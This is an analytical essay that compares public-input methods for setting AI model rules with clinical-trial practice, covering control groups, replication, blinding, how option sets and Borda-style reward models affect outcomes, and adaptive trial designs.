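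The draft also says that preferences are expected to differ between people and to depend on the situation the survey describes, and that researchers should describe that situation clearly and without bias. It doesn't assume a single correct preference behind the answers, yet it still calls for a written plan and sensitivity analyses. So the drug regulators' experts evidently don't think that robustness requires a true answer of the kind a clinical trial has.

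E9(R1) is stricter than E22 about defining what a study estimates. A research question under E22 might be how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit, and two teams could answer that with different populations and different summaries. Under E9(R1), both teams would have to state those choices in the estimand. A developer would do best to state its estimand as E9(R1) requires, then collect and check the answers as E22 suggests.

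The two texts also agree that preferences are limited as evidence. *ICH E22 guideline*, a set of slides by Pignatti from the European Medicines Agency, stresses that preference studies are optional and don't replace data on whether a drug works and is safe. OpenAI similarly weighed the crowd's views against risks that its data could not show. Preferences found in one place may also not hold in another. *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that European groups have asked how to adapt a study from one region for use in another. An AI developer with customers in most countries has the same problem on a larger scale.

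Neither guideline helps a developer choose one rule for people who disagree, because medicine can often avoid that choice. The FDA could approve the Maestro implant based on what some patients wanted, since anyone who thought the risk too high could decline the operation. But a model's default behaviour affects everyone who uses the model, including people who voted against that behaviour. OpenAI says future work could define several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. If users could choose among them, the developer would only need to know that enough people want each set. That is much closer to what a patient preference study can show. Some rules, such as a ban on helping with mass manipulation, would still have to be the same for everyone, because the people at risk from a permissive version are not the ones choosing it.

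## Is there anything like a control arm or a repeat trial?

A developer that trains a model on rules the public chose should be able to say what the public's input changed. Drug sponsors can say what a drug changed because some trial participants don't receive it, and the FDA has traditionally asked sponsors to show the result in two trials.

### What a placebo arm shows

Suppose pain falls by 3 points among patients on a new arthritis drug. Some of them would have felt better anyway, because people tend to join a trial when their pain is at its worst. If pain also falls by 1.8 points in the placebo arm, the drug accounts for only 1.2 points. *Controls of Clinical Trials* (2023), a training text from CACRS, explains that the control group shows what would have happened to the participants without the drug.

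A placebo also accounts for the effect of being treated at all. If a third group took no pill and improved by 1 point, the other 0.8 points of improvement in the placebo arm came from taking a pill and hoping it was real. ICH's international guideline *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as E10, treats placebo and no treatment as separate kinds of control, according to Huitfeldt (2001). A sponsor can also compare several doses of the drug, or compare it with an existing drug (an active control) or with patients outside the trial (an external control).

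The choice of control can be contentious. The company uniQure used external controls for its Huntington's disease gene therapy, and the FDA's former leaders wanted a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. According to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*, their successors decided the existing data were sufficient for a review, and the company applied for approval in September 2026.

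A developer might want to know how public input affected its model, which requires a second model trained without that input. If it also wants to know how the process affected participants' opinions, it needs a comparison group of similar people who did not take part.

### Two models trained on different constitutions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's existing Standard constitution, with no other differences between them. The models are long out of date, but few developers have published such a well-controlled comparison.

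| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |

The Elo scores come from paid raters, who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred at each turn. Raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, and a third model, Claude Instant 1.2, was the zero point. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of the time.

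It is unclear which model did better on harm. The paper's table labels the score "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model more harmful because it scored higher. In the text, Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness", which reverses the result, and then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful. The text's label is probably right, because the raters were choosing the response they preferred. The difference is small either way. Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant, and with 500 comparisons, a 53% win rate has a 95% margin of error of more than four percentage points.

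The result on bias is clearer. BBQ includes questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text. For example, the text might mention a young colleague and an old one, and the question might be which of them forgot a meeting. A model that picks the old one because of a stereotype gets a higher bias score. The Public model's advantage was comparatively large on disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility for people with disabilities.

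The Public model may also have scored lower on bias because it declined to answer more often. On a test built from opinion surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the Standard model's, and Huang and colleagues think more frequent refusals were the reason. Refusals could lower the bias score on BBQ because the right answer to an underspecified question is that nobody can tell.

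### Why the Standard model isn't a placebo

The Standard model is an active control, because it too had a constitution that Anthropic expected to work. Comparing against it helps a company decide whether to replace its own rules with the public's, but is a poor way to find out whether the public's involvement mattered. The two constitutions also differed in form. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while the Standard constitution focused more on discouraging bad behaviour. If positive wording reduces bias, Anthropic's staff could have got the same benefit by rewriting their own rules.

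A developer could separate these effects by training a third model on a constitution that its staff wrote in the same style and at the same length. A model with no constitution would instead show what this stage of training does. Claude Instant 1.2 couldn't serve as either control because it had product features that the two experimental models lacked.

Active controls also make it hard to interpret a tie. ICH warns that a trial that finds a new drug equivalent to an old one may have lacked "assay sensitivity", the ability to detect a difference if there was one. Both drugs might work, or the trial might have been too insensitive to show that one doesn't. The same doubt applies to the near-identical scores on knowledge and mathematics. Perhaps neither constitution did any damage, or perhaps the choice of constitution barely affects these scores. A developer could check by training a model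 on a deliberately bad constitution, with principles such as "Choose the response that is least accurate", and seeing whether its scores fall. The developer could also borrow dose comparison from drug trials, by replacing a quarter, half and then all of the Standard principles with the public's and seeing whether bias falls steadily.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the Public model's performance as "equivalent, or even superior" and says it points towards a more democratic kind of alignment. The measurements support that as far as they go, but they don't show whether the model did what the public asked, which Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to test. In early 2025, *C3AI* still said that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a constitution-trained model follows a particular principle.

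### One training run each

Training involves chance, such as in the order of the training examples. Using the same random seeds gave both models the same starting point, but two runs can diverge once their constitutions lead to different rewards. The ± figures in the table don't cover this kind of chance, because they come from the raters' choices between two finished models.

The nine results on bias all come from the same two models, so they aren't nine repeats either. One lucky run could have improved all nine at once.

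A developer would need at least four training runs on each constitution to get below the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test, even if every Public model came out less biased than every Standard model. If the constitutions made no difference, a single Public model would still come out less biased than a single Standard model half the time. The chance that all the Public models would beat all the Standard models is 1 in 6 with two runs on each constitution, 1 in 20 with three and 1 in 70 with four. A two-sided test doubles these chances because it also allows for the opposite result. The developer would have to train eight models instead of two, but could use small ones to save money.

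### People who did not deliberate

Comparing models can't show whether taking part changed people's views, which matters most when the process is meant to change them. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again.

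Meta used this method in October 2023 for a Community Forum on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A control group of another 1,108 people completed the two surveys but did not get the briefing materials or attend any of the event. Everyone rated 36 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

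The analysts subtracted the controls' average change from the participants' average change, a calculation called difference in differences.

| Proposal | Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use emotional cues, if the user is informed | Brazil | +0.48 | +0.49 | -0.01 |
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | US | -0.96 | -0.37 | -0.60 |
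| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | Brazil | -1.06 | +0.09 | -1.15 |
| Let users get a chatbot's help with a relationship without the other person knowing | Germany | -0.11 | -0.57 | +0.45 |

Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding. The Brazilian result on emotional cues shows why a control group is useful. Support rose by a statistically significant amount among people who deliberated, and without one the organisers could easily have credited the discussions. But support rose just as much among people who had only filled in two surveys.

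The German result is odder because the statistically significant difference between the groups came mostly from the control group, which became more opposed, while the people who deliberated hardly changed their views. Something in the news may have turned Germans against the idea and the discussions may have counteracted it, or the control group's average may have moved by chance.

The two groups were also less alike than the arms of a good drug trial. The survey company interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 expressed interest. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to the event and put the other 1,502 in the control group. The account of recruitment doesn't say whether this division was random. Even if it was, the groups could still have differed, because only 38.9% of those invited took part, while 73.8% of the controls completed the second survey. People willing to give up a weekend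 may be more open to changing their minds. A drug trial would try to follow everyone assigned to the drug, including those who never took it, but the forum sent its second survey only to invitees who attended.

Chang and colleagues compared the groups' opinions before the event. With 36 proposals, we would expect about two significant differences per country by chance. They found three in Brazil, two in Spain, one in the US and 13 in Germany. They call the German differences small, with the largest at 1.1 points, but only one of Germany's eight significant effects was as large as a full point. Five of those effects were on proposals where the groups had differed at the start, and all five gaps then shrank. If some of the original gap was due to chance, it would tend to shrink in a second survey anyway, so deliberation may have caused only part of the change.

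In E10's terms, the forum had a no-treatment control. That comparison can show the effect of the whole weekend, but not whether the discussions mattered more than the briefing materials or simply being in a study. A group that spent the weekend discussing something else would be closer to a placebo control. A group that got only the briefing materials would isolate the effect of the discussions, which would be useful to a developer because reading is much cheaper to organise.

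Other deliberations on AI have also used control groups. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes one with surveys before and after. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports another from October 2025, on Colorado's law about decision-making algorithms. The 2023 vote on Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's 2025 study had no control group. It was less important there because the aim was to record opinions, although reading other people's statements may also change a voter's mind.

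### One pivotal trial or two

According to BioPharma Dive, the FDA's practice of expecting two confirmatory trials, also called pivotal trials, dates from the 1960s. A second trial reduces the risk of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a trial will produce a significant result in its favour about 2.5% of the time, which is half of the usual 5% because the other half favours the placebo. Two independent trials will both do so 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625 of the time, which cuts false positives from 250 to about 6 per 10,000 ineffective drugs.

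Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, gave these figures when they announced that the FDA would no longer expect two trials. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Under the policy, a sponsor normally needs one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory findings about how the drug works or results from related drugs. The agency may still ask for more trials if the drug's mechanism is unclear, if the outcome is short-term or unstable, or if the first trial has a weakness.

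Since 1997, US law has allowed drug approval based on one trial and confirmatory evidence. AMX0035, an ALS drug, was approved this way, and its larger trial later failed. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies per new drug has been one since 2017. The announcement therefore brought the official default closer to common practice.

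The standing of the FDA's single-trial policy is uncertain. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced it. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Prasad has left too. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, pointed out that they had made the change in a two-page journal article, without formal guidance or rulemaking, and that the agency might go back to requiring two trials in most cases. As of October 2026, no final guidance appears to have settled the matter, and the Senate had not yet confirmed the nominee for commissioner.

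Makary argued that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. He has a point about chance, because a single trial protects against false positives as well as two do if the regulator requires a p-value below about 0.00125 instead of 0.05. The CENTAUR trial of AMX0035, with its p-value of 0.034, would have fallen well short of that threshold. But a stricter threshold can't protect against a mishap such as CENTAUR's shipping fault, which a second trial would be unlikely to repeat.

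Prasad and Makary reply that repetition doesn't help if every trial has the same defect. A poor control arm or a statistical plan written after the results can mislead in "two, three, or four studies". Both arguments are sound and also apply to public input.

### A second panel

A developer could repeat a public-input process by recruiting two panels from the same population and giving each its own moderators and its own team to merge the statements. This would test many decisions together, including some nobody thought to list in an analysis plan. But if the two constitutions differed, the developer would need separate sensitivity analyses to find out why.

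A developer comparing constitutions from two public panels would also need to decide how much they should overlap. The 2023 experiment suggests they should share more than about half their concepts, because the public's constitution shared about that much with Anthropic's existing one. If two panels of Americans also shared only half, the public's constitution would be no closer to another public constitution than to the company's, and a developer could hardly claim that it distinctively represented the American public's views.

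Requiring a rule to pass in both panels would mostly affect rules near the cut-off. A rule with a 95% chance of passing in each panel has a 90% chance of passing in both. A rule exactly at the cut-off has a 50% chance of passing in each and a 25% chance of passing in both.

Research on deliberation offers little guidance on how often panels agree. Johnson, Black and Morrell write in *Mini-Public Replication* (2022) that their field has underused replication. Their own study retested earlier findings about emotions in the Citizens' Initiative Review, where a small panel studies a ballot measure for other voters. Retesting a theory about deliberation is different from testing whether a second panel would reach the same verdict. *Experts and evidence* (2020) examines cases closer to parallel panels, three citizens' juries that considered wind farms in different parts of Scotland. Because the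 juries came from different places, a disagreement between them could reflect local circumstances or an unreliable process.

Meta's 2023 forum has the same limitation, but its results can be compared across countries. Chang and colleagues say that the forum amounts to four independent deliberations, because each country had its own sample. Deliberation had a significant effect on 22 of the 36 proposals in at least one country. Of those 22, 16 showed a significant effect in only one country, and none did in all four. On two proposals, significant effects went in opposite directions in different countries. For example, support for drawing on international organisations' views, even where they conflict with local ones, fell in Brazil and rose in Spain.

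Counting significant results makes the countries look more different than they were, because an effect can miss significance in one country by chance. With 144 comparisons, we would also expect about seven of the 30 significant effects to be due to chance. The size and direction of the effects are better evidence. In all four countries, deliberation lowered support for using past conversations without telling the user, and raised support for using them if the user knows and can delete the history. A developer could rely on those two shifts more than on any of the 16 that reached significance in only one country. But all four groups considered the same proposals with the same kind of briefing, so a slanted briefing could have pushed them all the same way.

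Two panels also have to be large enough to compare. The October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's law had 202 participants nationwide and 52 from Colorado. If opinion was evenly divided, the panels would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to rule out chance. Companies could share the cost of larger panels. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum of 503 people in India and the US that Meta ran with partners including Microsoft and PayPal. Each partner could instead run its own panel on the same question.

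A cheaper alternative, based on the FDA's one-trial policy, is for the developer to run one full process and then look for confirmatory evidence. It could ask 400 new people to vote on all 75 final principles. The margin of error for a principle with 85% support would be about 3.5 percentage points. In the original vote it was at least 6, because most participants saw only a fraction of the statements. This would check the votes but not the list of principles, since a new panel might have proposed different ones.

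### Which parts of blinding could a developer copy?

Participants in a vote have to know what they are voting on, so a developer can't blind them as a drug trial does. It can still hide who wrote each statement. Some of the seed statements in 2023 drew on Anthropic's constitution, and a participant who knew which ones might have judged them more kindly or harshly. The developer can also hide its own name, although people may have good reasons to want to know whose product they are shaping.

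People who deliberate know they are deliberating, and may report a change of mind because they think the organisers hope for one. Blinding can't prevent this, but the organisers can limit their own influence on the discussions. At Meta's forum, Stanford's software moderated the small groups, managed the speaking queue and nudged quiet participants, so no human moderator could steer a group towards the sponsor's preferred answer. The analysts could also work with groups labelled A and B, and find out only after finishing their analysis which one had deliberated.

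Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, ran a blinded repeat test. They brought the same online jury back to judge similar cases, but changed the members' pseudonyms so that people didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that a group's verdict might depend heavily on who spoke first. A developer could use the same method to test whether a panel repeats its own decisions, but it would not show what a different panel would decide.

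Blinding is easiest when people judge the finished models. In 2023, two of the researchers read both constitutions, wrote prompts that they hoped would produce different answers, and found that the differences matched the constitutions. For example, the Public model explained why scientists think the moon landing was real, while the Standard model declined to answer. Such examples are informative, but people who know which model gave which answer can easily see the pattern they expect. A developer could instead give an outsider 100 unlabeled pairs of answers and ask which answer in each pair came from the model trained on the public's constitution. Someone guessing would get about 50 right, and a score of 61 or more would be hard to attribute to luck.

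## What if the options are produced by the process itself?

Two panels can reach different results simply because their members voted on different statements. A drug trial's protocol fixes the treatments before the first patient enrols, but in a collective-input process, participants write some of the options as they go, or a language model writes them for that process. People can choose only among the options they see, so whoever supplies those options has some influence over the result.

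### Who wrote the options?

In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, and participants submitted 1,127 more. Only 275 statements remained after moderation, so about three quarters of what people wrote was not kept as a separate statement. Much of what the moderators removed was probably repetition or nonsense, but Huang and colleagues don't say how many statements were removed for each reason. The moderators also rewrote some statements, changing "Never sexually harass", for instance, to "The AI should never sexually harass users".

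Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference to the outcome, because the final list was long and only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They didn't test this, and a rough calculation suggests that the seeds reached far more people. If all 21 seeds stayed in, the other 254 statements arrived at a steady rate, and everyone cast 38 votes on statements chosen at random, the first 67 or so participants would have voted on every seed. The 500th would have seen about five seeds and the average participant between seven and eight, so the seeds would have received about a fifth of all votes. Polis gives new statements priority, so the true figures may be lower.

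The seeds could also have had an indirect effect, because the first participants read them before writing anything and later participants read what the first ones had written. The researchers had seen off-topic proposals in their pilots and were relying on the seeds to change what people wrote. If people learned the right format and scope from the examples, they probably picked up some content too.

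Anyone can test part of this by dropping the seeds from the published votes and running the grouping and ranking again. An analyst could also check whether early statements resemble the seeds more than late ones do. If the resemblance fades quickly, the researchers were probably right. To measure the whole effect, they would need a new panel that started from different seeds.

OpenAI's participants had less influence over the options because they could add criteria, but not prompts or responses. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance and acknowledges that they shaped the feedback. The prompts covered twelve principles in the Model Spec that people could plausibly consider subjective, so the study could reveal little about disagreement over the rest of the document.

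Language models wrote the responses, though the two published accounts differ on the details. OpenAI's 2025 report describes three responses that reflected different realistic opinions, plus one from GPT-4o, an older model. According to Hitzig and colleagues, a model listed points of view on the ideal answer, then wrote responses to match them, and the team picked four at random. Both accounts may describe the same procedure, but anyone repeating the study would need to know exactly how it worked.

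The choice of responses could also have affected OpenAI's headline result, the 80% agreement between participants and its ranking model. Four responses make six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. Suppose one response is so bad that people and the model agree on 95% of the comparisons that involve it, but on only 65% of the others. Overall agreement is then 80%, but it would be 65% if a sensible response replaced the bad one. A drug sponsor can similarly make its product look better by comparing it with a weak alternative.

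### How a near copy changes the winner

In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. Suppose 60 people prefer response A to response B, and 40 prefer B to A. A wins by 60 points to 40. Then someone adds C, a slightly clumsier copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B.

| Voters | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
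| 60 people | A | B | C |
| 40 people | B | C | A |

A now has 60 × 2 = 120 points, and B has 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B's supporters rank the copy between B and A, so they now put B two places ahead of A, while A's supporters still put A only one place ahead of B.

If participants can add options, B's supporters could do this on purpose. A's supporters could retaliate by pretending to prefer C to B, which would leave A with 120 points, C with 100 and B with 80. A Borda count therefore gives people a reason to misreport their preferences as well as to submit copies.

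The trick works here because everyone agrees that C is worse than B. If people were evenly split between B and C, each would get 90 points and A would still win with 120. Adding a deliberately poor copy of B can therefore help B more than adding a good one.

Collective Constitutional AI mostly avoided this problem. Participants judged each statement separately, so a copy couldn't change how many people agreed with the original. The researchers also removed duplicates and counted distinct ideas, which stopped copies from taking up extra places in the constitution. But Polis builds its opinion map from the votes on all the statements. Ten versions of a rule about free speech would give that dispute more weight in the map, which might change how Polis groups people.

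OpenAI's study is more exposed because its participants ranked responses against each other, and Hitzig and colleagues combined the rankings in what amounts to a Borda count. Asking the model for different points of view probably reduced the number of near copies, but picking responses at random could still have let some through. If the model had written six responses to a prompt, two of them nearly alike, a random pick of four would have included both 40% of the time.

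### Reward models as Borda counts

Developers don't have to choose a Borda count to end up with one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, the developer pools people's choices between pairs of responses to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, *u*. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices as well as possible under a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

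P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time, and a response that leads by one point should win 73% of the time.

The formula does not account for people wanting different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's preferences differ, this training ranks responses by their Borda count, defined as a response's average chance of winning against the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the scores fit the data as well as they can, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

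The proofs assume unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, and the result can be worse than a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that a simple reward model, which scores a response as a weighted sum of its features, can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

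The average win rate also depends on which rival responses the developer sampled. The table uses A, B and C again, with A and B equally common in the sample and C's share varying. Comparing a response with a copy of itself counts as a 50% chance of winning.

| Share of C in the sample | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.550 | 0.450 | A |
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
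| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | Tie |
| 33% | 0.567 | 0.633 | B |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row. Once C makes up more than a fifth of the sample, training gives B the higher score. Developers can set how strongly the chatbot's later training favours high-scoring responses, so this training can magnify a small lead. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, a common formula with a strength setting of 20 makes the higher-scoring one about seven times (e²) as likely as the other.

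*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar dependence in Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper proves that for some sets of preferences, the response that majorities rank best can finish anywhere except last, depending only on which responses the developer samples.

They also found a condition under which the sample can't change the order. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least as large a margin as A beats B and as B beats C. The example breaks this condition, since everyone prefers B to C but only 60% prefer A to C. How much the sample matters in practice therefore depends on how often real preferences break the condition, which seems most likely on contested questions. On those questions, someone who dislikes everything B stands for may still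 prefer it to C because C is a badly written version of B.

Many developers first reduce several people's judgments of a pair to the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This would protect A, which wins both of its contests, but it would treat a 60–40 split like a 99–1 split. Copies can still distort the ranking. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win, and adding a copy of B gives A a second.

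In an election, the list of candidates is final by polling day. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports Dai and Fleisig's contrasting point that a chatbot's possible outputs form a vast space and the model changes while the developer collects the data. The changed model's answers may then become the options in the next round of data collection. Chen and colleagues show that if each round relies heavily on the current model's answers and changes the model a lot, the results can swing back and forth without settling or narrow to a few extreme answers. More cautious settings keep the process stable.

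### Training methods that resist near-duplicates

Voting theorists call near copies of an option clones, and they have long looked for voting rules whose outcomes clones can't distort. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted this idea to reward models by requiring that adding a response very similar to an existing one barely change any response's score. They proved that standard training fails this test and proposed a weighted version that passes.

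The weighted method represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response. In one illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added beside one of those with a weight of 0.375, the two split that corner's weight and together have 0.42. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. Training then multiplies each comparison by the weights of the two responses in it, so a crowd of similar responses counts for little more than a single response.

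Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on the request "Describe Paris". A small OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, art came first. Under the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same. The test used one prompt and simulated people, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

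Their method also might not make A win in the earlier example. The guarantee assumes that people feel almost the same about near-identical responses, so a choice between B and C would be close to a coin toss, but in the example everyone preferred B to C. If A kept half the total weight and B and C had a quarter each, B would still lead A by 0.575 to 0.55.

The measure of similarity is another weak point. "Take the tablets with alcohol" and "Don't take the tablets with alcohol" share most of their words, and software that rated them as similar would treat opposite advice as near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that the weighted method removes much of the need to find and delete copies, but the developer must still decide when two responses count as close.

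A different approach, the maximal lottery, avoids scores. It gives each response a probability of being chosen, set so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in majority comparisons. If one response beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%, so A would win with or without C. If majorities form a cycle, in which each response loses to another, the lottery spreads the probability among several responses. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a chatbot by training it to do as well as possible against its strongest rival.

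Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near copies can, however close they are. For example, if 50.1% of people prefer a reworded version of the winning response to the original, and the reworded version also beats every other response, all the probability moves to it. That is harmless if the two versions are interchangeable, but a developer may care about a difference that most participants barely noticed.

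### What could a developer do about the option set?

The easiest remedy is to make the option set part of the estimand. The earlier estimand for Collective Constitutional AI already includes the moderation criteria and could include the seeds too, while OpenAI could specify the model and instructions that produced its responses. This takes almost no effort and prevents overclaiming, but it also narrows the finding. A developer that switches to a newer model to write the responses changes the estimand and can't compare this year's result directly with last year's. The developer will also train its chatbot to produce responses that were never in the set, so it has to assume that the preferences carry over to them.

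A more ambitious remedy is to treat the options as a random sample and repeat the process with new ones. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued for this in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). He complained that researchers tested a few dozen words and then drew conclusions about the whole language, as if other words could not have produced different results.

Suppose a developer tests whether people prefer cautious medical answers, using five sets of responses, each judged by 200 people. The cautious answer wins 82%, 74%, 79%, 68% and 77% of the time, averaging 76%. If the analyst pools all 1,000 votes and ignores the sets, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 percentage points. If the analyst treats the five sets as a sample of the sets the developer could have used, the margin is 6.6 points. A developer writing a general rule needs the larger margin, because the smaller one applies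 only to these particular responses.

Fresh sets of responses require more participants. In CoVal, an average of about 17 people contributed to each of 986 prompts, so using four sets per prompt would leave about four people for each set. To keep 17 on each, OpenAI would have had to recruit roughly 4,000 participants instead of 1,000, or cut the prompts from 986 to about 250. Since OpenAI already picked its responses at random, it could reasonably try multiple sets on a small number of prompts first.

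A vote is harder to repeat when participants write the statements, because each run can develop differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands. Some could see how often earlier listeners had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided this group among eight separate "worlds". The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest varied widely between worlds. Although Polis works differently from a download chart, it shows well-supported statements more often, so early luck could matter there too, and a single run can't show how much.

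The remaining remedy is an aggregation rule that is unaffected by duplicate options, such as the weighted method, a maximal lottery, or separate agree-or-disagree votes on each option. But the weighted method needs a defensible measure of similarity, majority contests don't account for the size of the majority, and separate votes don't show which of two popular options people prefer. Switching rules also changes what the process estimates, so a developer should choose the rule before the vote.

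None of the three can supply an option that nobody proposed. In the earlier example of 100 people and a question about a painkiller's maximum dose, an answer with a warning beat both a plain answer and a refusal head to head. If nobody had thought of the warning, refusal would have beaten the plain answer by 60 to 40. Every reasonable voting rule picks the same winner when there are only two options, so a developer that checked its result under several rules would have called refusal robust, even though 65 of the 100 people would have preferred the answer with a warning.

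A developer can at least estimate how much is missing. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea from Alan Turing, that ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If 150 of the ideas in 1,127 submissions had come from only one person each, about 13% of further submissions would contain a new idea. A high figure would be a good reason to keep the process open longer. The estimate covers only what similar participants would have written after seeing similar examples, so it leaves out ideas that the seeds discouraged or that occurred to nobody.

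### Trials that add treatments midway

Platform trials are an exception to the medical rule that a trial fixes its treatments at the start. Several treatments share one control group, and the organisers can drop some and add others while the trial continues. STAMPEDE, a British-led trial in advanced prostate cancer, began in 2005. In November 2011 its organisers added abiraterone, after another trial found that the drug prolonged life in men with later-stage disease. Over the next two years or so, STAMPEDE randomly assigned 1,917 men to hormone therapy alone or with abiraterone. The death rate was 37% lower with abiraterone.

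The organisers compared the men on abiraterone only with control patients who joined during the same period. Men who had joined in 2006 might have been diagnosed later or received different care, so including them could have made the drug look better or worse than it was.

A public vote that accepts new statements has the same problem. Suppose a survey company recruits mostly younger people first and older people later. A statement included from the start gets 80% support from 100 early voters and 70% from 100 late ones, for an average of 75%. A statement added halfway through also gets 75%, all from late voters. The two look equally popular, but among people who could vote on both, the newer one leads 75% to 70%. An analyst can correct for this by comparing statements only on votes from the same period.

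ICH's draft guideline E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), covers trials that change as they run. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* that the guideline defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data accumulating in the trial. The European Medicines Agency, which also consulted on the draft, describes it in *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* as guidance for confirmatory trials, in which the sponsor specifies the possible changes beforehand and makes them after an interim analysis.

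ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025. FDA published the US version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), that September, marked "Not for implementation". As of October 2026, ICH does not appear to have adopted a final text, so the details may change.

According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the draft's main principles include controlling false positives, estimating the treatment effect properly and protecting the trial's integrity. False positives become more likely when a sponsor looks at the data repeatedly and stops at the first good result. If a drug does nothing, five equally spaced looks at the usual 0.05 threshold will produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time. A sponsor can prevent this by planning the looks and using a stricter threshold at each.

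It is less clear how well E20 fits platform trials. STAMPEDE's organisers added abiraterone because of evidence from outside the trial, whereas E20's definition covers changes based on the trial's own data. Some people who sent comments to EMA asked for explicit recognition of platform trials, which suggests that they found too little about such trials in the draft.

In one respect, a Polis vote is closer to E20's definition than STAMPEDE was, because the software uses the votes so far to decide which statements to show next. A developer could specify beforehand how the software will weight statements, who may add them, how moderators will judge them and when submissions close.

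The principle about estimation matters too, because picking the best performers tends to exaggerate how good they are. Suppose 100 statements all have 80% support in the population, and each gets 139 votes. By chance alone, the ten highest-scoring statements would average about 86%. If new participants voted on those ten, the average would fall back to about 80%. So the developer should publish the selected statements' support from a fresh vote, not from the vote that selected them.

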